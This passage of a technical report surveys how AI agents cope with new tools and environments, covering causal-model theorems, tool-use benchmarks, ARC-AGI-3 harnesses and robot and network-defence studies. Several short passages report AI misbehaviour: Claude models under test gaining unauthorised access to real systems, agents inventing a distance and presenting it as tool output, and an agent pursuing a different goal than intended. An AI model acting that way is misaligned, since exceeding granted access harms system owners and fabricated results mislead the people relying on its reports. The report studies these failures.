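The film company may notice that dubbed films get low ratings. Removing the dubbing will help if it causes the low ratings, but not if the company just dubs its worst films. A causal model represents such differences. It consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with enough kinds of shift must have learned such a model, however it was trained. The theorem has these premises:

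1. A fixed set of variables describes the environment and includes every common cause of any two of them. The agent may observe only some of them.
2. The agent makes a decision and receives a score, called its utility, which depends on the decision and on the environment. The decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect the score.
3. The best policy is not the same in every version of the environment, so the agent has something to adapt to.
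4. The shifts are *local interventions* and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, for instance by fixing its value, adding a constant or turning every yes into a no.
5. The agent learns which shift has occurred and, for every such shift, its expected utility is at most δ below the best possible.

Someone who knows the agent's utility function and its policy under every shift can therefore reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the utility. The reconstruction is exact if δ is zero. If δ is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may be missing. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The only exceptions are those where the probabilities cancel exactly.

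#### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a recommender scores 1 if it recommends a film to someone who would like it or withholds it from someone who would not, and 0 otherwise. It therefore recommends the film whenever more than half of customers would like it.

An observer wants to find the share p of customers who would like the film if it were dubbed. She tells the recommender that the film is dubbed and that a random share q of the customers have been replaced by people certain to like it. The share who like it is then q + (1 − q)p. If the recommender needs this share to pass one half, and it starts to recommend the film when q passes 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.2.

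She then tells the recommender that the film is not dubbed, and it recommends the film straight away. This time she replaces customers with people certain to dislike the film, and the recommender stops recommending it when q passes one sixth. So (5/6)p = 0.5, and p is 0.6. From the recommender's choices alone, she learns that removing the dubbing raises the share who like the film from 20% to 60%. If the recommender were slightly less than optimal, it might switch a little early or late, and her estimates would be slightly off.

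Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under these shifts. They compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without experimenting, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

#### What the theorem leaves open

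The theorem applies to agents that handle *every* local intervention on every variable. An agent that handles only some shifts may have learned only part of the causal model, or a shortcut that happens to work for those shifts. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If two causal explanations fit the data equally well, an agent cannot learn from the data which is right, and it will fail under some shift.

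New tools may also fall outside the premises. Richens and Everitt note that adding variables to the environment is not naturally a local intervention. For example, a new calendar command for proposing another time adds something that the old model did not contain.

The second premise excludes most of what this section has described, because the assistant's commands change the calendar and the company's promotions change what people watch. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related theorem for agents that pursue goals over many steps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends that theorem to agents that act partly at random, have less general abilities or cannot observe everything. These theorems show that the policy contains enough information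 to reconstruct a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan.

A causal model does not ensure the right goal either. The theorem takes the utility function as given, but the CoinRun agent acted as if it had a different one. Such an agent could use a perfect understanding of the game to reach the end of the level faster.

### Harm that no later step can repair

An agent in an unfamiliar environment often has to act to find out what its actions do. *General agents contain world models* concludes that some learning during use is unavoidable when nobody can obtain an accurate model of the environment in advance. A recommender can explore with little risk, since a bad suggestion wastes at most one of Clara's evenings. But if the assistant tries "delete" in the new calendar program to see what happens, every guest gets a cancellation.

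Small risks add up over many trials. If each unfamiliar command has a 0.1% chance of destroying something permanently, an agent that tries 100 of them has a 9.5% chance of doing so at least once. The bounds for imitation learning understate this danger because they assume that the penalty for any single step is at most 1. DAgger even requires the imperfect policy to act, so that it reaches the situations where it needs correction.

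Cartagena and Teixeira point out that people can ignore or filter harmful text before it does damage, whereas a tool call may have irreversible consequences as soon as it runs. In some of their trials, a separate program blocked forbidden calls. This reduced leaks of private information for all six models but did not detectably change how often the models attempted forbidden calls. Such a block can prevent harm only from actions that someone has thought to forbid.

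Developers can let an agent practise on a copy of the real system, but it will learn only about the consequences that the copy reproduces. Testing also carries risk: Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company could start the office assistant on a test calendar with no real guests, then require a person's approval the first time the assistant uses any command that it cannot undo.

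## Can an agent use a tool that was not in its training?

To use a new calendar program, an agent has to find out which commands the program has, choose the right one, fill in the details and interpret the reply. Most current agents get this information by reading a written description of the tool when they need it, so they can in principle call a tool they have never met. In experiments, though, agents often rely on the names and sequences of calls they practised in training.

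### A token for each tool, or a description to read

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. ToolkenGPT, which Hao, Liu and colleagues presented in 2023, adds one token to the model's vocabulary for each tool. Every token v has an embedding wᵥ. The model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers h and gives each possible next token the score wᵥ · h. Training adjusts only the tool tokens' embeddings, using examples of the tools in use. When the model picks a tool's token, it stops writing ordinary text and fills in that tool's inputs.

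The score has the same form as a predicted rating in matrix factorisation, and the design has the same weakness. The model is identity-bound, so a new calendar program has no token, and the assistant cannot call the program until someone collects examples of its use and fits an embedding to them.

The alternative is to put the tools' descriptions in the prompt. The model then works from observable information about a new tool, as a shared encoder does for a new user. If there are too many descriptions for the prompt, the agent can look them up as needed. *ToolCompass* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps with 473 commands. Its agents can request a list of the apps, then a list of one app's commands, then the details of a single command.

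An example from Lv and colleagues shows how a description leads to a result. A user gives the telephone number of a place in Beijing and asks where the place is.

1. The prompt describes twelve tools. According to its description, `caller_id_lookup` finds a place's name from its telephone number and needs one input, `tel`. No tool goes directly from a number to a location.
2. The model writes `{"tool": "caller_id_lookup", "args": {"tel": "00001433"}}`.
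3. A separate program detects this call, runs the tool and adds the result, the place's name, to the text that the model reads next.
4. The model calls `search_map_coordinates` with that name, receives a longitude and latitude, and gives them as its answer.

The names of the places are random letters, so the model cannot answer from memory.

### What happens when familiar tools change

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), Lv's group trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to use these twelve tools. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning (imitating recorded solutions) and the other by reinforcement learning. The group used 6,050 training tasks and 880 test tasks, which needed between one and six tool calls. The test tasks were about places absent from the training database. With the tools unchanged, the original model solved 29.3%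 of the test tasks, the fine-tuned model 82.3% and the reinforcement-learning model 91.4%.

The researchers then changed one aspect of the tools at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each trained model solved. Where they tested a change on several tools separately, the figure is the average.

| Change | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| A tool's name replaced by synonyms | 78.5 | 90.3 |
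| A tool's name replaced by a random code | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Familiar name kept, but the description rules out its old use | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| A tool sends the agent to a replacement | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| A tool returns nothing, though another would work | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| A tool applies a different price discount | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| All tools moved to a medical setting | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| Order of the tools reversed | 39.7 | 43.6 |

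These figures are averages over all 880 tasks, including those that never needed the changed tool. When only one tool changed, the effect on the tasks that needed it was therefore larger than the average.

#### Names and descriptions

In the forbidden-tool test, a familiar tool keeps its name but gets a new description. For example, the distance tool now checks the connection by returning a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, and a tool with an unfamiliar name calculates the distances. In one recorded failure, the agent still called the old tool and gave the Beijing-to-Shanghai distance as its answer to a question about two other places.

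In the same test with the tool for adult ticket prices, 1.6% of the model's calls went to the forbidden tool before any training. The share rose to 37.9% after 200 steps of fine-tuning, then fell to 23.4% after 800. Lv and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as fine-tuning continues, but in this test it partly recovered between 200 and 800 steps. After reinforcement learning, the share was 4.8%.

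Small changes to a tool's name could also reduce accuracy. Adding "1" in the middle of the adult-price tool's name lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 82.3% to 66.9%, although the tool did the same job. The reinforcement-learning model was almost unaffected.

A model can read a new rule and still fail to apply it. When the adult discount changed, the fine-tuned model had to work out a full price from a discounted price of 18.8 and a new factor of 0.1. It wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94, but it is 188. The answer 94 would have been right for a factor of 0.2, the old discount for children.

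#### Feedback from the tools

Some tools require a code number called a mode. In one test, the tool for measuring the distance between two places rejected a call with a message that it now required mode 3 instead of mode 2. The reinforcement-learning model called the tool again with mode 3. The fine-tuned model mistook the message for information about the two places and looked up an unrelated telephone number.

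Both models had more trouble when a tool returned nothing, because they had to notice the problem without an error message. Explicit guidance helped the reinforcement-learning model far more. It solved 89.1% of tasks when the reply named a replacement tool and 62.5% when the reply was empty.

#### A new order of steps

In training, the agent could get coordinates from a name, a telephone number from coordinates, and a name from a telephone number. The hardest test reversed these lookups, so finding the coordinates of a named place took two calls instead of one. The agent had to get a telephone number from the name, then coordinates from the number. The descriptions explained the new order, but both models often acted as if the old one still applied.

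In the medical setting, the researchers changed the requests, the names and the descriptions of all the tools, but kept each tool's place in the circle. The reinforcement-learning model solved 87.8% of these tasks, about twice as many as when the order was reversed. It coped much better with new names than with a new order. If the office assistant has always practised inviting guests before booking a room, it may therefore have less trouble with a calendar whose labels are unfamiliar than with one that requires booking the room first.

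#### Tasks that have become impossible

In another test, a necessary tool failed and no other tool could replace it, so the right response was to report that the task was impossible. The original model did so in 12.2% of cases, and the fine-tuned model in 0.2%. After an error message, the fine-tuned model typically made up a distance and presented it as the tool's output.

The reinforcement-learning model often detected the failure but still tended to answer. In one case, its output stated that the distance tool was unavailable, then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise". Every training task had a solution, and the reward depended mainly on the final answer, so the model had no chance to learn that refusing could be correct.

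### Why reinforcement learning adapted better

The recordings used for fine-tuning contained only successful calls, so the model had no examples of what to do after an error, a missing result or an instruction to use another tool. Lv and colleagues think it learned to continue a familiar sequence whatever the tools returned.

The reinforcement-learning model tried each task several times. Its reward weighted a correct answer at 0.8 and a correctly formatted one at 0.2. Many early attempts included failed tool calls, so the model gained reward by responding to error messages by trying something else. This gave it some practice in situations created by its own mistakes, much as DAgger does for an imitating policy.

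The comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the experience it provides. A fine-tuned model might also learn to read error messages if its recordings included some.

The model trained with reinforcement learning did worse than the fine-tuned model when Lv's group surrounded the request with polite but irrelevant text. Its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 61.0%, while the fine-tuned model's fell only from 82.3% to 75.2%. An assistant trained with reinforcement learning might therefore struggle with long-winded users even if it copes well with renamed tools.

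### Training on things that go wrong

To test whether better examples would help, Lv's group altered some of the recorded solutions. They call this perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. The altered examples made up 30% of the training data and were of three kinds:

- Unexpected replies: a tool rejects a call or suggests another, and the recording shows the corrected call.
- Fatal errors: a necessary tool fails with no replacement, and the recording ends with a refusal.
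- Rewording: another language model rewrites the names and descriptions of the tools.

The next table shows results after 800 training steps. The middle column gives the loss of accuracy on the adult-price version of the forbidden-tool test, as a percentage of accuracy with unchanged tools. Without altered examples, accuracy fell from about 82% to 41%, a loss of about half.

| Altered examples | Loss on the forbidden-tool test | Impossible tasks refused |
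|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 0.2% |
| Unexpected replies only | 30.1% | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors only | 38.9% | 99.2% |
| Rewording only | 14.9% | 2.1% |
| All three | 4.1% | 99.6% |

Much of the fine-tuned model's weakness therefore came from gaps in its training examples. Rewording helped most with the forbidden tool, probably because the model could no longer rely on names. Examples of recovering from an error had almost no effect on refusals, which improved only when the data contained refusals.

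The 99.6% refusal result covers only one kind of impossible task. In both training and testing, a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it. The model may have learned to recognise that situation without learning to recognise other impossible tasks, such as a request with a missing address. It is also unclear whether this training helps when the order of the tools is reversed. The paper reports large gains for reversed order, but the figures it gives there for models trained without altered examples match its results for the medical setting.

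A later test on other tools was less encouraging. Fang and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning and tried it on AppWorld with Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The model solved 51.6% of tasks that needed apps absent from training, compared with 56.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Lv's group designed the method for fine-tuning, so this was not an exact replication, but the result suggests that practice with one set of disturbances may not prepare an agent for a new app.

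The original experiment was also small. It used a single model and twelve tools for looking up places and prices, and nearly all the new tools did jobs the old ones had done, alone or in combination. When the researchers replaced the simulated distance tool with a real service for driving distances and retrained both models, they saw the same patterns. But a test with one live tool is little evidence of how the results would carry over to software with hundreds of commands.

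### When trial calls are worth making

An agent may need to try an unfamiliar command to find out how it works. But AppWorld limits each task to 40 turns, so an agent that tries too many irrelevant commands can run out of turns. Fang's group studied this trade-off by training agents on 90 tasks and testing them on 585 others. Of the test tasks, 168 needed only apps from training, while 417 also needed simulated versions of Amazon or Gmail, which no training task used.

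The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents solved after three kinds of reinforcement learning. The ordinary kind rewards only the final outcome. MatchTIR also rewards individual tool calls that match a reference solution. ToolCompass, the method by Fang's team, also groups calls by what they do.

| Training | 4B model, familiar apps | 4B model, unseen apps | 9B model, familiar apps | 9B model, unseen apps |
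|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.33 | 56.83 | 70.83 | 61.15 |
| MatchTIR | 69.05 | 53.96 | 75.60 | 58.27 |
| ToolCompass | 70.63 | 64.75 | 78.17 | 70.02 |

Rewarding tool calls that matched a reference helped with familiar apps and hurt with unseen ones. On tasks with unseen apps, MatchTIR's agent averaged 20.9 calls, compared with 31.6 after ordinary training. It made fewer wasteful calls, but it also did less useful exploration.

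A language model classified the calls by purpose. It counted a trial as useful if it was plausible and revealed something new and relevant, even if it produced an error. Ordinary training led to 10.5 useful and 12.8 unproductive trials per task. MatchTIR made only 4.2 useful trials. ToolCompass made 12.6 useful and 4.1 unproductive trials, out of 26.5 calls in total.

One task was to buy a pair of earbuds and choose the cheaper way to gift-wrap them. The ToolCompass agent first tried to place the order with the wrong numbers for the payment card and address. After an error message showed that the numbers were invalid, it looked up the right ones and completed the purchase in 29 calls. The agent with ordinary training got the same error and looked up the same details, but then used its last ten calls on things such as reviews and browsing history, and never completed the order. MatchTIR's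 agent stopped after 15 calls without trying to pay. The shop was simulated, so mistaken orders did no harm.

#### How ToolCompass groups calls by function

Fang and colleagues noticed that, after ordinary training, a model's internal representations of its tool calls clustered by app. The representation of a search in a music app was close to those of other music commands and far from that of a search in a shopping app. ToolCompass is meant to bring the representations of the two searches closer together, so that what the agent learns about searching for songs also helps it search for products.

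A language model first sorted AppWorld's ordinary commands into 14 functions, such as listing items, sending messages and deleting things. Training used only the labels for apps in the training tasks. For each call, the method takes the numbers that represent it inside the model and passes them through a small extra network, which produces a list z of 128 numbers with length 1. Each function k has a typical direction μₖ, called its prototype, also with length 1. The probability that the call belongs to function k is

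p(k | z) = exp(μₖ · z / τ) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ · z / τ)

The sum runs over all the functions, and τ controls how sharply the probability depends on the direction. Fang's group set τ to 0.4. The formula follows from treating each function as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve on the surface of a sphere.

The first part of the loss is small when calls point towards the prototype of their own function, c:

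L_var = average over calls of −log p(c | z)

The second part is small when different functions point in different directions. If z̄ₖ is the average direction of a batch's calls with function k, then

L_sep = average over k of log [ average over j ≠ k of exp(z̄ₖ · μⱼ / τ) ]

The full loss adds these to the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, L_task:

L = L_task + 0.02 · (L_var + 2 · L_sep)

Suppose there are only two functions, searching, with prototype (1, 0), and sending, with prototype (0, 1). A search call at (0.8, 0.6) is given a 62% probability of being a search, so its L_var is 0.47. If training moves the call to (0.96, 0.28), the probability rises to 85% and L_var falls to 0.17. If this is the only search call in the batch, its contribution to L_sep also falls, from 1.5 to 0.7.

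After each batch, the prototypes move slightly towards the average directions of the latest calls. The agent uses the extra network and the prototypes only during training, so once finished it needs no more computation per token than an agent trained in the ordinary way.

#### How much does the grouping help?

On the unseen apps, ToolCompass raised the larger model's success rate from 61.15% to 70.02%. LOOP, the strongest competing method that Fang's group tested, reached 67.15%, about three points below ToolCompass.

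How training uses the function labels also matters. Adding a standard classifier that predicts each call's function only raised the smaller model's success on unseen apps from 56.83% to 57.31%, while ToolCompass reached 64.75% with the same labels. Even so, the smaller model completed every variant of a task in only 29.5% of the scenarios with unseen apps, so an office assistant that handles one booking correctly may still fail on a slightly different one.

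Amazon and Gmail were new apps, but many of their commands did familiar things. In a harder test on another benchmark, FTRL, the researchers left three whole functions out of training, including calculating and summarising. ToolCompass scored 60.4 and ordinary training scored 56.7, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards answering all parts of a question with few calls. So the grouping also helped somewhat with new functions, though less than with new apps on AppWorld.

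#### Frontier models without extra training

Fang's group also gave AppWorld to four large general-purpose models, with the same instructions and turn limit but no further training.

| Model | Familiar apps | Unseen apps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.24% | 63.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.83% | 58.51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.24% | 55.64% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.33% | 54.92% |

"Familiar" and "unseen" here refer to the smaller agents' training tasks. The large models did not train on those tasks in this experiment, and nobody outside the companies knows which similar apps their earlier training covered. They still did 3 to 15 points worse on the unseen Amazon and Gmail tasks than on the familiar ones, so the unseen tasks are probably harder. The larger ToolCompass model's gap of about eight points between the two groups therefore does not show how much worse it did because it had not trained on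 these apps.

The large models' scores also show how well an agent can do by reading tool descriptions. GPT-5.5 did better on the Amazon and Gmail tasks than the nine-billion-parameter model with ordinary training on AppWorld. With ToolCompass, the small model scored higher than GPT-5.5, but only after practice in the same environment with the same style of commands, so the result does not show that it would do better with an arbitrary new tool.

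### What other methods train on

Several other methods change the training examples instead of the model's internal representations. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) trained models on pairs of situations with the same request. In one kind of pair, the model first has no suitable tool and should answer directly, then gets one and should use it. In the other kind, it first has only a weak tool and then a better one as well. For a question about New York's best restaurants and their cuisines, the weak tool might list the restaurants without the cuisines. The model has to rank all the available tools before it calls one.

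The training set contained 33,286 examples with 834 artificial tools. After training on this set, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool in 90.2% of test cases, compared with 48.1% after fine-tuning on the original data. For Mistral-7B, fine-tuning on the original data lowered the score from 45.3% to 18.3%, while training on the paired examples raised it to 80.3%. These totals mix seen and unseen tools, and the same language model generated the extra tools for both training and testing. The results are good evidence that contrasting examples help an agent choose between similar tools, but weaker evidence that they help with software from a new supplier.

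*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolMaster, a method that trains agents to try out tools and use what they learn to solve a task. The agents first imitated 1,500 runs in which a stronger model did this, then practised by reinforcement learning. ToolMaster raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on a set of film-database tasks outside the training data from 69% to 86%. Four other training methods lowered it to between 56% and 68%, so training on some tools can make an agent worse at using others.

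The benefit was much smaller for a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which already solved 79% of the film tasks without training and reached 82% with ToolMaster. When Fang and colleagues ran the method on AppWorld, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning on unseen apps by only 0.7 percentage points for both model sizes. Learning to experiment seems to help most when the model starts out weak or the tools behave in ways that a few trials can reveal.

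#### Changing the description instead of the agent

A supplier can also make a new tool easier for agents to use by rewriting its description, which requires no retraining and can help every agent that reads it. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) takes this approach, and *Beyond Static Toolsets* (2026) keeps adapting the documentation as tools change.

In tests by Lv's group, a simple change of name lowered the fine-tuned model's score by up to 15 percentage points, so a supplier could avoid some failures by keeping familiar names for unchanged commands. But a clear description did not stop the same model from calling a forbidden tool, and explaining a new order of steps was not enough for either model. If an agent does not follow the descriptions it is given, improving them will not help much, and the agent needs different training.

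### Robots with unfamiliar physical tools

A physical tool usually comes without a description, so a robot has to infer from its shape where to hold it and which part to use. *MimicFunc* (2025), by Tang, Xiao and colleagues, starts from a single video of a person using a tool. It uses a few key points to build a coordinate frame around the part used for the task, such as the bowl of a spoon. It then finds the corresponding frame on a new tool, and the robot repeats the motion relative to that frame. In their experiments, the robot could transfer a skill to tools with different shapes. Like ToolCompass, the method links tools by what they do instead of how they look or where they come from. The new tool must have the same function as the one in the video, so a robot that has watched someone scoop with a spoon may be able to use a ladle but would need another demonstration to use a knife.

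## How well do agents cope with environments they were not trained in?

A new environment can change what an agent sees, what its actions do and which results count as success all at once, whereas a new tool changes one thing the agent can use. Agents' scores in new environments range from near perfect to no better than random. These scores depend on how varied the training was and on what the agent can find out and remember in the new environment.

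### Families of environments

Researchers usually treat the environments that an agent might meet as a family with some shared structure, such as the levels of a video game, the kitchens of a city or the computer networks of different companies. Each member has a *context* c, which stays the same throughout one attempt at a task. For the office assistant, the context is the calendar program it has to operate, which determines what each button does. The agent trains in some contexts and should do well in all of them. In its simplest form, the score of a policy π is

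J(π) = E_c [ E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | c ] ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The inner average covers chance events within one environment, and the outer average covers the different environments. As with groups of customers, a million steps in one kitchen still count as only one kitchen.

### Why a visible world can act like a hidden one

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that agents face a problem that does not arise in ordinary prediction. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map that shows where they are, or look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so it learns to use the map. But if it has not seen enough maps to read at least 95% of new ones correctly, it would do better in a new zoo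 by looking through the windows.

The general argument runs as follows:

1. Limited training does not settle how the rest of the family behaves. Several possible worlds M fit the training data D, each with a probability P(M | D).
2. In a new environment, one of these worlds is the real one. It stays the same throughout the attempt, but the agent cannot see which one it is.
3. The agent is therefore in a partly hidden environment, even if its camera or screen shows everything there is to see.
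4. If the probabilities are right, the policy's expected score in the new environment is its average score over the possible worlds:

   J_new(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) · J_M(π)

5. The policy that maximises this average can differ from the best policy for every single world. It generally needs a memory, because the result of each action helps to show which world the agent is in.

Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard model of acting with incomplete information, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's own lack of knowledge.

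#### Two doors and two possible worlds

Suppose a delivery robot has to leave a room by door A or door B. A sign shows which one is the exit, but in a style the robot has not seen before. Given its training, there is a 60% chance that the sign means A and a 40% chance that it means B. The robot loses one point for each wrong try and gets at most ten tries.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Try A every time | 4.0 |
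| Choose at random each time, with a 55% chance of A | 0.98 |
| Try A, then B if A is wrong | 0.4 |
| Look through a window first, which costs 0.2 | 0.2 |

A robot that always tries A leaves at once in 60% of cases and loses all ten points in the other 40%. If it cannot remember its last try, it does better by choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4. If it can remember, it needs only one wrong try to learn which world it is in.

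Looking through the window loses the fewest points unless the robot can read the sign, in which case looking wastes 0.2 points in either world. A robot that trains only in rooms whose signs it has memorised will therefore learn not to look. Looking is worthwhile only if its penalty in points is smaller than the probability that the robot's first guess is wrong. If the robot were 95% sure of A, trying A and then B would lose only 0.05 points on average.

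#### Guessing the same wrong answer again

Ghosh's group found this behaviour in a simple game in which an agent classifies photographs of clothing, losing a point for each wrong label and guessing again until it is right. An agent trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method gave the same label at every step, so if its first guess was wrong, it repeated the mistake for the rest of the game. The researchers compared it with one agent that guessed at random after a mistake and another that worked down its list of likely labels. All three did equally well on the training photographs, but the standard agent did worst on new ones.

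Adding random noise to an agent's actions is not a general solution, because the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is in each situation. The problem disappears if one policy is best in every possible environment, or if the agent trains in enough environments to learn how to interpret what it observes. The theory assumes that P(M | D), the probability of each environment M given the training data D, is correct, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a large neural network.

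### Games

Procgen is a set of video games whose levels come from a program, so testers can choose how many levels an agent trains on. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced it in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and found that agents could need as many as 10,000 training levels to do about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Ghosh and colleagues trained an ordinary agent on only 50 levels of a maze game. It became worse at new mazes as training went on and ended up doing worse than the random policy it had started with.

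Ghosh's group propose a method called LEEP, which trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels. It penalises each policy for differing from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than the ordinary agent on new levels of three games and about the same on a fourth. It also avoided the decline in the maze game with 50 levels. Training four separate policies without the penalty helped less. LEEP hedges between possible environments, but its policies keep no record of which actions have already failed, and the group describe it as a crude approximation to the full solution.

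#### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a much harder test in which agents play unfamiliar, abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to act to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games use no language and require no outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The score also depends on how few actions the agent needs compared with people.

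The best scores rose quickly during 2026:

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* helps to explain the low early scores. The foundation, which runs the benchmark, reviewed 160 recordings of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models explored, and often understood the immediate effect of an action but formed a false theory of the game as a whole. They also dropped correct ideas and kept wrong ones.

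ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by July the model had completed five public demonstration games that no earlier model had beaten.

#### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A *harness* is the program that passes each game screen to the model and sends back the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window. The table gives scores and the approximate cost of each run for different amounts of reasoning.

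| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning made a large difference to Astra's score in the standard harness but almost none with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness.

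This fits the argument by Ghosh's group. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to use what it has already found out, and it may forget something important if it keeps only a few notes. An earlier model showed the same effect. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's past reasoning and condensed its long conversations. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

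Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the benchmark is meant to compare. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to all of a provider's customers. He acknowledges that different settings make it harder to compare providers. The 62.7% is therefore more useful for comparing Astra with other models, while the 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do with a good memory. TNW notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which news reports often compare with the 99.9%, came from the standard harness.

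ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Given the scores, this result must come from runs with the adapter. Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand and used them to plan. Unlike the earlier models, it could usually form a correct theory from what it observed.

These are strong results on unfamiliar games, but the games are easier to explore than most workplaces. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's own caution that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one trial is enough to learn what it does. Workplaces are less predictable, since a colleague who accepts a nine o'clock meeting on Monday may refuse one on Tuesday. This kind of game was probably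 also more familiar by September than in March, because developers could practise on the public demonstration games. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra was trained on.

### Websites and desktop programs

*Mind2Web* gives an early measure of how much worse agents do on unfamiliar websites, using three test sets that differ increasingly from its training data. The strongest model its developers trained got 52% of steps right on familiar websites, 39% on new websites from familiar sectors and 40% on websites from new sectors. Accuracy therefore fell mostly because the websites were unfamiliar, and moving to a new sector did not lower it further. An agent that has learned to book flights on one site may have as much trouble with another airline's site as with a library catalogue.

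That result came from small models in 2023. *WebGym* used a far larger and more varied training set than the 2023 work, and tested only on websites absent from training. Training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's success rate on these tests from about 26% to 43%, which shows that practice on many websites can carry over to new ones. It does not show how much the unfamiliarity of the test websites lowered the model's success rate.

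Most evidence about the largest commercial models concerns hard tasks rather than unfamiliar environments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls Astra the world's best computer-use model. Benchmarks of desktop work such as OSWorld 2.0 can test a claim like that, but a high score does not show that a model could do the same tasks in an unfamiliar program. To test that, evaluators would have to know which programs the model was trained on, or write a new program and keep it private until the test. The tests with simulated shopping and email apps described earlier come closer, but large models may already have been familiar with the real services.

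### Robots in new homes

In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that were absent from its training data, on jobs such as tidying bedrooms and putting dishes in the sink. The company varied the number of homes and other places in the training data, and performance in new homes generally improved as the number grew. With about 100 places, the robot did about as well as a version that had also trained on data from the test homes.

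This comparison is a better test of novelty than a high score alone because it keeps the test homes fixed. It also suggests that the number of different homes a robot needs to train in can be manageable. But the robot had practised the same kinds of jobs, and the test homes, though new, were a familiar kind of environment. A workshop or a hospital ward would differ more from its training.

Later in 2025, the company presented π\*0.6, which also learns from its own practice and from people's corrections. It folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. This is impressive, but a demonstration in one home is little evidence of how often the robot would fail in others.

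### Defending an unfamiliar computer network

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between an identity-bound agent and an inductive one. The agents defend a simulated network against an attacker who starts with control of one computer and tries to take over others. At each step, an agent can act on one computer, for instance by checking or resetting it.

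All the agents use a graph neural network to compute an embedding zᵢ for each computer i from its own features and its neighbours'. They differ in what they do next. The identity-bound agent joins the embeddings into one long list in a fixed order, so each computer has its own place in the list and its own parameters. The inductive agents apply the same function to every computer. If fₐ(zᵢ) is the score for taking action a on computer i, the probability of choosing that action is

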